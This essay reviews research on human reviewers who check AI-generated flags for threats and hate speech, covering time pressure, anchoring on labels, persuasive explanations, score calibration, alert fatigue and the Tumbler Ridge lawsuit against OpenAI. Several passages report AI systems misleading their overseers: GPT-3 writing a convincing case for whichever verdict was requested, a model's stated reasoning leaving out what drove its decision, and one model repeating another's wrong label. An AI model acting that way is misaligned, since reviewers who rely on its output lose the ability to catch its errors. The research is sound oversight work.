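The result is weaker evidence that time pressure increases reliance than it looks, because Padmakumar and colleagues took that effect as known and used it to validate their new measure. If the score had not risen under time pressure, they would presumably have doubted the score.

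### Why a clock changes people's decisions

One explanation is that hurried people skip forming their own judgement. The medicine puzzles fit this. Timers cut the average time of participants who saw the recommendation straight away from 76 seconds to 41. The pathologists' results fit it too. In a model of their final estimates, the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50 under the countdown, while the weight on the AI system's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. One participant in the hotel study said that on timed reviews they "ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". But everyone in that study had to record an answer before seeing the machine's, and time pressure still hurt their performance, so skipping their own judgement can't explain the whole effect.

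Rastogi and colleagues' results suggest that people may instead check only the cases that look odd. The planted mistakes contradicted what participants had learned in training, and participants rejected nearly half of them even with ten seconds. On the other 28 cases they disagreed with the machine only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit, although it was wrong on seven of them, judging by the accuracy figures. Extra time helped people reject mistakes that stood out but did little for the rest. A false flag on "If Dan is late again I'm going to kill him" doesn't look odd, because the sentence contains the kind of wording the software is supposed to find.

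The account that Rastogi and colleagues favour is that following the machine is a sensible trade. Checking costs time, and if the advice is usually right, most checks change nothing. In their experiment, 15 extra seconds raised the rejection of wrong advice by 19 percentage points. The benefit per case is therefore:

gain in correct decisions = 19 points × share of advice that is wrong

If 90% of the advice is right, taking the extra time leads to about two more correct decisions per hundred cases, and many people would reasonably not bother. If only 1% is right, as in the scanned-message example, it leads to about 19 more.

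This account explains why hurried people often do better with the machine than without it. In the medicine puzzles, accuracy under time pressure was 51% for people working alone and 74% for those who saw the recommendation first. The account doesn't explain why people kept hurrying after the timers were gone, or why participants in the hotel study rushed with ten seconds to spare. Habit and anxiety must be part of the reason.

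A message reviewer who has learned that 99 flags in 100 are false alarms would save time by rejecting them, and might dismiss a real threat without reading it. The experiments mostly used advice that was right more often than not, so they can't show whether a hurried reviewer will accept too many flags or reject too many when nearly all of them are wrong.

When time is scarce, reviewers could be given more of it for cases where the machine is less confident. Rastogi and colleagues tested a schedule that gave people 25 seconds when the AI system was unsure and 10 when it was confident. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other schedules, but participants who were told about the system's confidence rejected more of the mistakes it made when unsure. Their proof that such a schedule is optimal assumes that extra time doesn't improve decisions on the confident cases. That assumption fails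 for hate speech classifiers, because many of their false alarms have very high scores and would get only ten seconds of review.

### From half an hour to a full shift

The experiments are far shorter than a working day.

| Setting | Time per item | Timed judgements per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown | 10 with AI advice |
| Hotel reviews, Haduong and Smith | 30-second limit | 8 |
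| Student results, Rastogi and colleagues | 10 to 25 seconds | 36 |
| Medicine puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues | 60 seconds suggested | about 29 |
| Moderators in India | 17 to 19 seconds under quota | about 1,500 a shift |

The kind of time pressure also differs between experiments and practice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists at work face a pile of cases rather than a countdown on each one. A reviewer with a queue can spend three minutes on one flag and make up the time on the next ten, which a participant with a fixed countdown cannot do.

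The experiments also can't show what fatigue does, because a session of 20 or 30 minutes ends before it would set in. A long shift could plausibly improve or worsen a moderator's judgement. By her thousandth item, she has seen most kinds of joke and may spot a false flag faster than she did in the morning, but she may also have stopped opening the surrounding conversation hours ago. Swaroop and colleagues saw five minutes with a timer change how people worked after it was gone, which is a reason to fear the second effect. The habits a moderator forms during a busy morning may likewise persist into the afternoon, even if it is quiet.

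It is also uncertain how far results from online workers apply to professionals. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the two groups without time pressure. Professional tutors who saw a wrong AI label on a tutoring question got the answer wrong 66% of the time, against 76% for online workers, so expertise helped, but most of the tutors' answers were still wrong. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI system, but the pathologists as a group still moved towards its advice under the countdown.

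## What happens when reviewers see the machine's label first

In the timed experiments, researchers mainly varied how much time people had. Other researchers have set no time limit. They give one group a text with a machine's label attached, give another group the same text without it, and compare the answers.

A flag reviewer is nearly always in the position of the group that sees the label. Even if the screen hid the score and the suspected rule, she would know that the software had flagged the message because it was in her queue.

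### Five people and twenty labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most thorough test on text. The researchers hired 410 online workers to label texts and collected over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from recorded conversations in which New Yorkers talked about Covid-19 vaccines and the help they had received during the pandemic. For each excerpt, workers could choose one or more of 20 labels, or none. One label was "Family & Friends", for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision.

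Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Each annotator worked with one of four screens:

- the excerpt and the 20 labels, with no suggestion;
- the same, plus a line headed "Suggested tags:" with the labels that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had chosen;
- the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI:";
- the 20 labels with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

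Schroeder and colleagues then worked out what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also chosen.

| Annotators who had to agree | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen, without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Full agreement was most common, at 38%, when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't put them off. Suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had somewhat less influence, with a majority choosing 65% of them.

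A majority vote can exaggerate an influence that all the voters share, so these figures may overstate how far any one person moved. The table's three rows imply that a single annotator must on average have chosen between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and between 65% and 78% with them. That is still a large shift, and it is a problem for organisations that try to catch mistakes by having several people review the same flag. If all of them see the label first, a vote will filter out their individual slips but not the mistakes that the label led them into.

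Annotators took longer when they saw suggestions, averaging 66 seconds per excerpt with highlighted labels and about 78 seconds with a list, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. Those who had suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. A reviewer who feels sure of her answer may see less reason to open the rest of the conversation.

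To find out whether people had stopped thinking, Schroeder and colleagues hid two test questions in each person's set. About 12% of the answers to these were wrong, with no significant difference between people with and without suggestions. But the test questions were excerpts on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. They would catch somebody who clicked at random but not somebody who read attentively and went along with GPT-4 on the doubtful excerpts, as many people probably did.

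The suggestions changed what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. The label "Basing decisions on data", for speakers who had considered research or evidence before deciding about the vaccine, applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts when people worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's list. That moved it from the rarest of the three personal motives on the list to a tie for second. Flagging software also looks for rare things, and a few extra confirmations can multiply the count in a rare category.

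It isn't clear that 19 is the wrong number. People who have to consider 20 labels for every excerpt will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their writers, found several cases where a model correctly identified something the annotators had missed. One was an Italian comment, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", that pointed to a vegetarian writer. The project showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own choice. Since the New York excerpts had no answer key, the experiment can't show when suggestions were useful reminders and when they led people astray.

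The results probably also apply more to hard judgements than easy ones. The annotators agreed only modestly with one another even without suggestions, and people are easier to sway when they are unsure. The annotators were also members of the public with no connection to the speakers, nothing to lose from a wrong label, and no deadline. An experienced school counsellor might resist a label better, but she might have only 50 seconds to decide, which could make resisting it harder.

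### How deferring reviewers make software look accurate

Organisations often judge their software by comparing its output with people's decisions. A common score for this is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is 1 when the software flags everything it should and nothing else, and it falls towards 0 when either precision or recall is low.

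The accuracy of the program's score depends on the reviewers' decisions. Suppose the program flags 100 messages, and reviewers who judge independently and make no mistakes confirm 40 of them and find 20 threats it missed. Suppose a second group sees the program's labels first, confirms 85 of the same 100 flags, and finds the same 20 missed threats.

| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who see the label first |
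|---|---|---|
| Flags confirmed | 40 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Threats the program missed | 20 | 20 |
| Measured precision | 40% | 85% |
| Measured recall | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% | 85 ÷ 105 = 81% |
| Measured F1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The program flagged the same messages both times, but even its recall seems to have improved, because the 45 harmless messages that reviewers wrongly confirmed now count as threats it caught.

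Schroeder and colleagues found an effect of about this size. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 when scored against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when scored against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. An organisation that saw only the second set of scores would conclude that the model was ready for use, even though the model had influenced the people whose labels it was scored against.

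If developers train the next version of the software on flags that reviewers have confirmed, it will learn the current version's mistakes as correct answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn of this cycle in *Bias in the Loop*.

Linguists ran into the problem years before language models. In the 1990s, the builders of a large collection of grammatically labelled English sentences found that correcting a program's output was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better, more consistent results. Many later projects copied the method. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested it with five students who had two months of training followed by months of labelling sentences.

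Parsers are programs that work out how the words of a sentence depend on each other. For each of 360 sentences, different students corrected three draft analyses, one by a fellow student and one by each of two parsers. Nobody told them who or what had produced a draft. Measured against the corrected student drafts, both parsers got about 82% of words right. Measured against the corrected drafts from one of the parsers, that parser got 88 or 89% right and the other got 84 or 85%, so the comparison favored whichever parser had supplied the drafts.

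The labels had also become worse. Another student, who had not worked on the sentence, ranked the versions without knowing where they came from, and preferred the one that began with a human draft in 57 to 64% of disagreements. So anchoring affected trained people on a task with detailed written rules, even when they didn't know a machine was involved. Trust in machines therefore can't be the whole explanation, and another part is that an existing answer is easier to keep than to change.

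A second model won't necessarily catch the first one's mistakes. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, the average F1 was 0.62, so the two models agreed with each other more than either did with unassisted people. Seeing another model's label can also sway a model's judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test on real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 re-checked 222 messages that a smaller model had labelled wrongly. It repeated the mistake in 66% of cases when it couldn't see the earlier label and in 82% when it could. A company that has a language model double-check its flags should at least hide the first label from it.

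### Judging before and after the advice

Researchers need cases with known answers to test whether a label makes people's answers worse. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants. For each defendant, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence, then rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating from a supposed AI system, which was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

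Half of the participants saw the system's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement before they saw the rating. The system rated the third defendant wrongly, and 66% of the people who had not yet seen that rating judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had.

The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the rating from the start. At least 17 of the 74 gave up a correct judgement they had made moments earlier. This matters for any blind review, in which people judge without seeing the label, if they can change their answer once it appears.

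Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating, while 67 chose "medium", so the bad advice mainly made people doubt what seven witnesses had told them. Someone reviewing the message about Dan may have no "medium" button. If her organisation tells her to confirm when in doubt, a wrong label can lead her to confirm the message as a threat just by making her unsure that it is a joke.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 people nine cases with clearer witness statements and asked for the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the system to guilt, the average answer was 18 among people who hadn't seen the system's rating and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the system to innocence, the average was 80 without the rating and 71 with it. A shift of about ten points wouldn't change many verdicts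 in cases this clear, but it could in a borderline case.

In the first experiment, correct advice helped about as much as wrong advice hurt, but in the second, correct advice made no significant difference. That makes sense if the cases were easy enough for people to get right on their own.

The machine's advice may also keep influencing people after it stops. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples made up of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on the samples that were 60% dark. People who had the AI's help misclassified about a third of these samples, while people without it misclassified 4%. In a second phase without the AI, people who had worked with it still misclassified 24%, compared with 6% for those who had not. A warning about the AI's errors reduced the 24% to 15%. A reviewer who has spent months confirming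 flags on a certain kind of joke might likewise keep seeing threats in such jokes after the software improves.

Beck and colleagues found that seeing the software make mistakes early on did not make reviewers more wary. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables of company greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no difference to how they handled the other seven. Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more, as those who had said a week earlier that they were sceptical of it caught more of the wrong figures than those who liked it.

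Workers also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one. They accepted more wrong figures but spoiled fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. Requiring reviewers to write a reason for rejecting a flag but not for confirming it would probably have a similar effect. When most flags are wrong, reviewers would then confirm far more additional wrong flags than correct ones.

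The kind of mistake mattered most. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and 77% of those copied from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which figures counted. Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so some of these mistakes may have been too hard for the workers anyway. A false flag on a joke is closest to the last kind of mistake, because the software has the right words but has misapplied the rule.

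### The argument from time

The best argument for showing the label first is that it can save a lot of work. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had people check the labels that DeepSeek-V3, a language model, gave to Polish texts. Each text had 24 yes-or-no labels for emotions and tone. Two annotators first corrected the model's answers on 40 text fragments, and they agreed with the model and with each other 70 to 80% of the time. When they then labeled independently, without the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the answers first.

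Many managers would do the same. If a blind check took 50% longer, the 20 analysts in the earlier example would need 75 seconds per flag instead of 50, and the organisation would have to hire ten more.

Two annotators and 40 fragments are weak evidence, though, and the paper gives no figure for the fall in agreement. If the blind round used the same fragments, the annotators may also have remembered some of the model's answers. But the result could be right without contradicting the MIT experiment. Langner and colleagues asked for intuitive reactions to a text, and people working alone apparently reacted much as the model did, so its labels had little room to change their answers. There was more room in the New York excerpts, where people working alone chose less than half of GPT-4's labels.

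A small trial of blind review can mislead if it uses ordinary texts. People and software mostly agree on these, so the label will seem harmless, but the cases that matter for the person flagged are the ones where a careful reader would have disagreed with the software.

The time saved may depend on the design of the screen. Langner's annotators had all 24 answers filled in and only had to change the ones they disputed. The MIT annotators worked fastest with suggestions when the labels were already highlighted, but even then they were slower than people without suggestions. A moderator with only two buttons has few clicks to save, so any large saving would have to come from reading or thinking less.

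### When following the label is an improvement

If the software is right more often than the reviewer, anchoring on its label could improve decisions. Experiments on lie detection are a good test of this, because people do little better than guessing when they judge from text alone whether somebody is lying.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a classifier that was right about 67% of them. Then 2,040 participants each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies. If they called it a lie, its author could lose a bonus. Without the classifier's verdict, participants accused 19% of authors and were right in 46% of their judgements. With it, they accused 30% and were right in 56%.

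The label clearly helped, because nearly all the extra accusations were correct. Per 100 statements, correct accusations rose from about 8 to 18, while false accusations of honest authors rose only from 11 to 12.

Even so, when the classifier labelled a statement a lie, only 40% of participants who saw the verdict without asking for it made the accusation. Another group could buy the verdict for five pence. About a third did, and 85% of these buyers made the accusation when the verdict was "lie". Flag reviewers don't choose to see each label, but they work for an organisation that has paid for the software and expects them to use it, so it is hard to say which group they would resemble.

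People don't always follow a label that would help them. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, used similar statements and a classifier with 69% accuracy. Participants who saw the classifier's score answered on a slider that started at that score. When they could move it freely, their accuracy was 51%, no better than chance and about the same as that of people who saw no score. Both groups agreed with the classifier 47% of the time, so there is no sign of anchoring. When participants could move the slider by only ten points, accuracy was 67%, because they could rarely overturn the classifier's answer.

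The human reviewers did not improve overall accuracy. The classifier wrongly flagged 40% of truthful statements, while the people who could overrule it wrongly suspected only 24%, but they missed three-quarters of the lies. Overall accuracy gives both mistakes the same weight, which is fair in an experiment where half the statements are lies. If almost every writer is innocent, a reviewer inclined to believe people would prevent far more mistakes than she would make.

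Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, got a similar result on a task closer to moderation. They asked 232 people whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the judgement of an earlier group of annotators, which may have anchored them already. Accuracy was 48% when people also saw a trained model's verdict and 50% when they didn't, although the verdict was the most informative help offered. Short notes on evidence that the annotators had missed raised accuracy to 61%.

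If the software's precision is higher than the share of flags a reviewer would judge correctly by herself, she will make fewer mistakes by accepting every flag than by judging them herself. That is the case for hash-matching, which is almost always right. With newly typed threats at a precision of 0.9%, a reviewer who judged only half of the flags correctly would still do far better than one who accepted them all.

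How much a reviewer's own judgment adds depends on what she can see. Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants read a stranger's plans and had no way to find out whether the plans were plausible. A reviewer who gets only an excerpt of a message is in a similar position, and if the software is reasonably precise, she may as well follow it. A reviewer who can open the thread and has time to read it often has information the software lacks. Seeing the label first can do the most harm in her case, because she may give up a better judgment than the software's.

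To find out which quantity is higher, an organisation has to have people judge some of its flags without the label.

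## Why reviewers defer to scores and explanations

Most reviewers see more than a label. Beside "possible threat", the screen may show a score, a sentence explaining the verdict, or a claim about the software's past accuracy, and any of these can make a reviewer more willing to agree with the label.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes how automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a machine fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. A flag reviewer can make only the second mistake, since unflagged messages never reach her. People follow wrong advice because they miss the signs of an error or think the machine's judgement is better than their own.

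### What a score of 0.92 means

A classifier gives a message a score of 0.92 when its wording is much closer to training examples that people labelled as threats than to those they labelled harmless. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, reviewers can easily read 0.92 as a 92% chance that the writer is dangerous. That reading is roughly right only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that about 92% of messages scoring around 0.92 are threats.

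Even a score that was calibrated in testing overstates the chance of a threat when threats are rarer in real use. Suppose developers test a classifier on 2,000 messages, half of them threats. A hundred of the messages score around 0.92, and 92 of those are threats, so those scores are calibrated. A school then runs the classifier on 100,000 messages from pupils, of which 100 are threats.

| Messages scoring around 0.92 | Threats | Harmless messages | Share that are threats |
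|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 92 of 1,000 | 8 of 1,000 | 92% |
| At the school | about 9 of 100 | about 800 of 99,900 | 1% |

The classifier is no worse than before. It still gives this score to 9.2% of threats and 0.8% of harmless messages, but the school has 999 harmless messages for every threat. The general rule is:

real odds of a threat = score ÷ (1 − score) × (odds of a threat in use ÷ odds in the test)

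For a score of 0.92 this is 11.5 × 1/999, or a chance of about 1.1%.

An organisation can correct the scores by labelling a random sample of its own messages. The school's screen would then show 1% instead of 0.92 for the same message. The queue would stay in the same order, so the score would be just as useful for deciding what to read first, but few reviewers would confirm a flag because its score was 1%.

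Even a corrected score only estimates how often the people who labelled the data would call such a message a threat. It doesn't reflect anything the classifier hasn't seen, such as who Dan is. A very high score doesn't always mean a clear case either, since some tweets with very high scores in the audit by Tonneau and colleagues were merely offensive.

Newer reasoning models could supply another number, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer and the length of those steps may show how hard a case is. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, had 1,854 people and six such models decide which of two invented posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models' intermediate steps were 51% to 306% longer.

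A platform could use the length of a model's reasoning to pick out cases that need more time, but this works much better for types of posts than for single posts. The correlation between people's decision times and the length of the models' reasoning was 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson grouped decisions by type of offensive language, but only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions. People also decided fastest when only one of the posts contained a racist or homophobic slur. A joke containing the word "kill" might likewise look like an easy case and get no extra time.

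### Explanations that change people's minds

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested how people respond when software gives reasons for its verdict. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to explain why a tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, and it produced an explanation for whichever side they requested. They then recruited 2,400 people in the United States to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with three people rating each combination of tweet and explanation.

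One tweet suggested banning Nazis before worrying about what its writer tweets. GPT-3 generated an argument that the tweet was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. Two of the three people who saw the tweet alone rated it 2, while two of the three who read the argument rated it 4.

| Average hatefulness rating | No explanation | Argument that it is hateful | Argument that it is not | Both arguments |
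|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Tweets labelled hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

A flag normally comes with an argument for flagging the message. In this experiment, that argument raised the hatefulness ratings of harmless tweets but not of hateful ones, because people already considered those hateful.

Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets, which is probably too high an estimate. They counted a tweet as misjudged if its majority verdict differed from that of three other people who had seen no explanation. The original annotators had split two to one on half of the tweets, so some verdicts would have changed with any new group of three. The shifts in the averages are better evidence of the explanations' effect.

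Showing both arguments barely changed the averages, but the arguments take time to read. The most detailed version averaged 173 words, which takes about 43 seconds at four words a second. That is nearly all of the 50 seconds the analysts in the earlier example have per flag. Of the 300 people who got this version, 69 didn't scroll to the end, and there were fewer misjudgements when the researchers excluded those 69.

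In a newer experiment, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave the same choice to people reporting illegal posts. The 450 participants in Germany had to decide which legal provision a post broke. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest had no help. Each participant with help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

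When the advice was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the advice was right, the single suggestion did slightly better, at 87% against 82%, though that difference could be due to chance. People who saw a single suggestion were also faster, taking a median of 204 seconds against 236. Taken at face value, these figures imply that showing arguments on both sides produces more correct answers if the advice is wrong more than about one time in seven. Message flags are usually wrong far more often than that.

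Plausible mistakes misled people most. People were much better at rejecting an irrelevant provision than one close to the right answer. A false flag on a joke about killing someone is also a plausible mistake, so reviewers may find it hard to reject.

The experiment provides less evidence about innocent writers, because the wrong answers were mostly other offences and the researchers excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts. Seeing both sides didn't make people more lenient. Among those whose wrong advice was an overly broad provision, 92% of the people who saw both sides chose a severe response such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

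A model's stated reason for a flag may also not be its real one. Davidson notes that written reasoning can leave out information that affected the decision. A reviewer who finds the stated reason convincing may therefore not have assessed what caused the flag.

### Explanations that moderators can check at a glance

Professional moderators may be harder to mislead. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (*Explainability and Hate Speech*, 2024) asked 25 moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came without an explanation, a third with the policy rule they had supposedly broken, and a third with the relevant words tagged. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

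The policy rule did not affect speed. Most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it. The tags cut the average time per post by 1.34 seconds from 18.14, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. Accuracy did not drop even on harmless posts and on hateful posts with wrong tags.

These moderators knew their policy well and could quickly compare a tag with the words it marked, whereas Wang's participants were members of the public who had to weigh a whole paragraph of argument. That probably explains much of the difference in results, although the two experiments also measured different things.

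Human annotators made the tags in the Snapchat experiment and the researchers corrected them, so the tags were better than software could produce at the time. Nine in ten of the posts were hateful, so accepting the explanation was usually right. Moderators still complained about the inaccuracies they spotted. At a precision of 0.9%, nearly every set of tags would support a false flag. The tags for the message about Dan would mark him as the target and "going to kill him" as the threat. A reviewer who compared them with the text would find nothing wrong unless she opened the rest of the conversation.

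Saving 1.34 seconds per item over a 1,500-item shift frees 33 minutes, enough for 11 three-minute checks. Moderators will have that time for checks only if their employer doesn't raise the quota.

### A record of past accuracy

A supplier could truthfully describe the hypothetical system that scans 10 million messages a day as 99.9% accurate, even though 99% of its flags are wrong. It misclassifies only about 10,010 messages, but nearly all of its correct decisions are harmless messages it didn't flag, which the reviewer never sees. She needs to know what share of flags like the one in front of her turned out to be correct. Even that figure will be too high if earlier reviewers confirmed wrong flags because they had seen the label.

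Vague assurances about an adviser can also affect people's decisions. In Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. When the adviser was an AI system, the better description made people change their answers more often, by just under two percentage points. The effect was much larger among people who already trusted AI.

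Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets reacted sensibly to what they had been told, but the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the description didn't show how reliable the adviser was. A reviewer whose supplier calls its software "rigorously tested" can't tell whether that description is any more informative unless she sees the test figures.

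A system's good record can also make people careless, even when the record is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### Who defers

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most. They scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After advice from an AI system, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. The pattern fits what they expected, but some of those changes were corrections, because the advice was often right. The study also had few experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

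Skill at the task also mattered. People who identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. A reviewer who knows the slang in a message has a similar reason to keep her own reading of it.

The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages are of all the easier rounds, including ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing. The cadets still followed wrong advice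 less often after the researchers adjusted for this, so military training may be part of the reason. But the two surveys were three years apart, and cadets chose whether to take part.

Reviewers can also defer too little. Rosbach and colleagues warn that the more experienced pathologists, who relied less on the AI system, may underuse accurate advice.

Some people defer selectively. Dutch researchers gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and found no general tendency to follow it. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Predictions from an algorithm and from a human expert had similar effects.

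If flag reviewers behave like this, a school could have a serious problem even if its staff reject most false flags. A counsellor might dismiss a joke from one pupil and confirm the same joke from another whose name or dialect she associates with violence. The average number of flags she confirms would not reveal this difference in treatment.

### When reviewers stop believing the alerts

Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way. After hundreds of false alarms, they may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. Each of the 20 analysts in the earlier example receives about 505 flags a day, of which four or five are real threats, so an analyst who rejected every flag unread would be right more than 99% of the time. A supervisor who re-checked 50 of those decisions at random would have a 64% chance of finding no mistakes.

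It isn't certain how quickly people lose trust in a system. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more once they had seen it fail, even if it was usually reliable. But the workers checking emissions figures for Beck and colleagues, described earlier, were no warier after three wrong figures in a row. Ten figures may be too few to reduce trust, and a reviewer sees that many flags in a few minutes.

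Kahn and colleagues' evidence of excessive distrust may be weaker than it looks. They report that cadets and members of the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. But the public's figure is based on 1,592 rounds, almost exactly the number expected if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If they did, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

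Kahn and colleagues also describe a real case in which people rejected a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. The crew may have found this reassuring identification harder to accept than a warning, because ignoring a real attack could have killed them.

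*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on how people respond to algorithmic scores, names the type of task and the level of automation as signs of which failure is more likely. For reviewers of flags, precision and the cost of each mistake are probably at least as important. If a reviewer has no time to read a flag and thinks only of the consequences for herself, she will confirm it when:

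chance the flag is right × cost to her of missing a threat > chance it is wrong × cost to her of a false confirmation

In the example, there are 111 false flags for every real threat. If missing a threat is more than 111 times as bad for the reviewer as confirming a false flag, it is in her interest to confirm everything. If the two mistakes are equally bad for her, as under an accuracy target that counts every error equally, it is in her interest to reject everything. The same software, with the same precision, can therefore produce blind agreement in one organisation and alert fatigue in another.

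### What happened after Tumbler Ridge

A reviewer who wrongly confirms a flag often never learns of the mistake, but a missed attack can become international news. On 10 February 2026, according to police, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school, and died by suicide.

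OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence in June 2025 but did not alert the police. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that the province has sued the company over this. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, describes the central allegation that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The lawsuit bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

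If the allegation is true, the reviewers recognised the threat and made their own judgement, which people above them rejected. In that case, giving the safety team more time or a better screen would not have changed the outcome.

It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew in June 2025, because that depends on how many other accounts contained similar conversations and how many of their owners were dangerous. If there were thousands of such accounts and almost all the owners were harmless, reporting every one would have sent the police to many innocent people. The case for calling the police was much stronger if there were only a handful.

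The consequences for OpenAI are easier to see. British Columbia wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. MobileSyrup reports in *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) that OpenAI faces several other lawsuits. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) writes that Canada's federal government has said a report on the shooter's conversations raises "serious questions" about the company.

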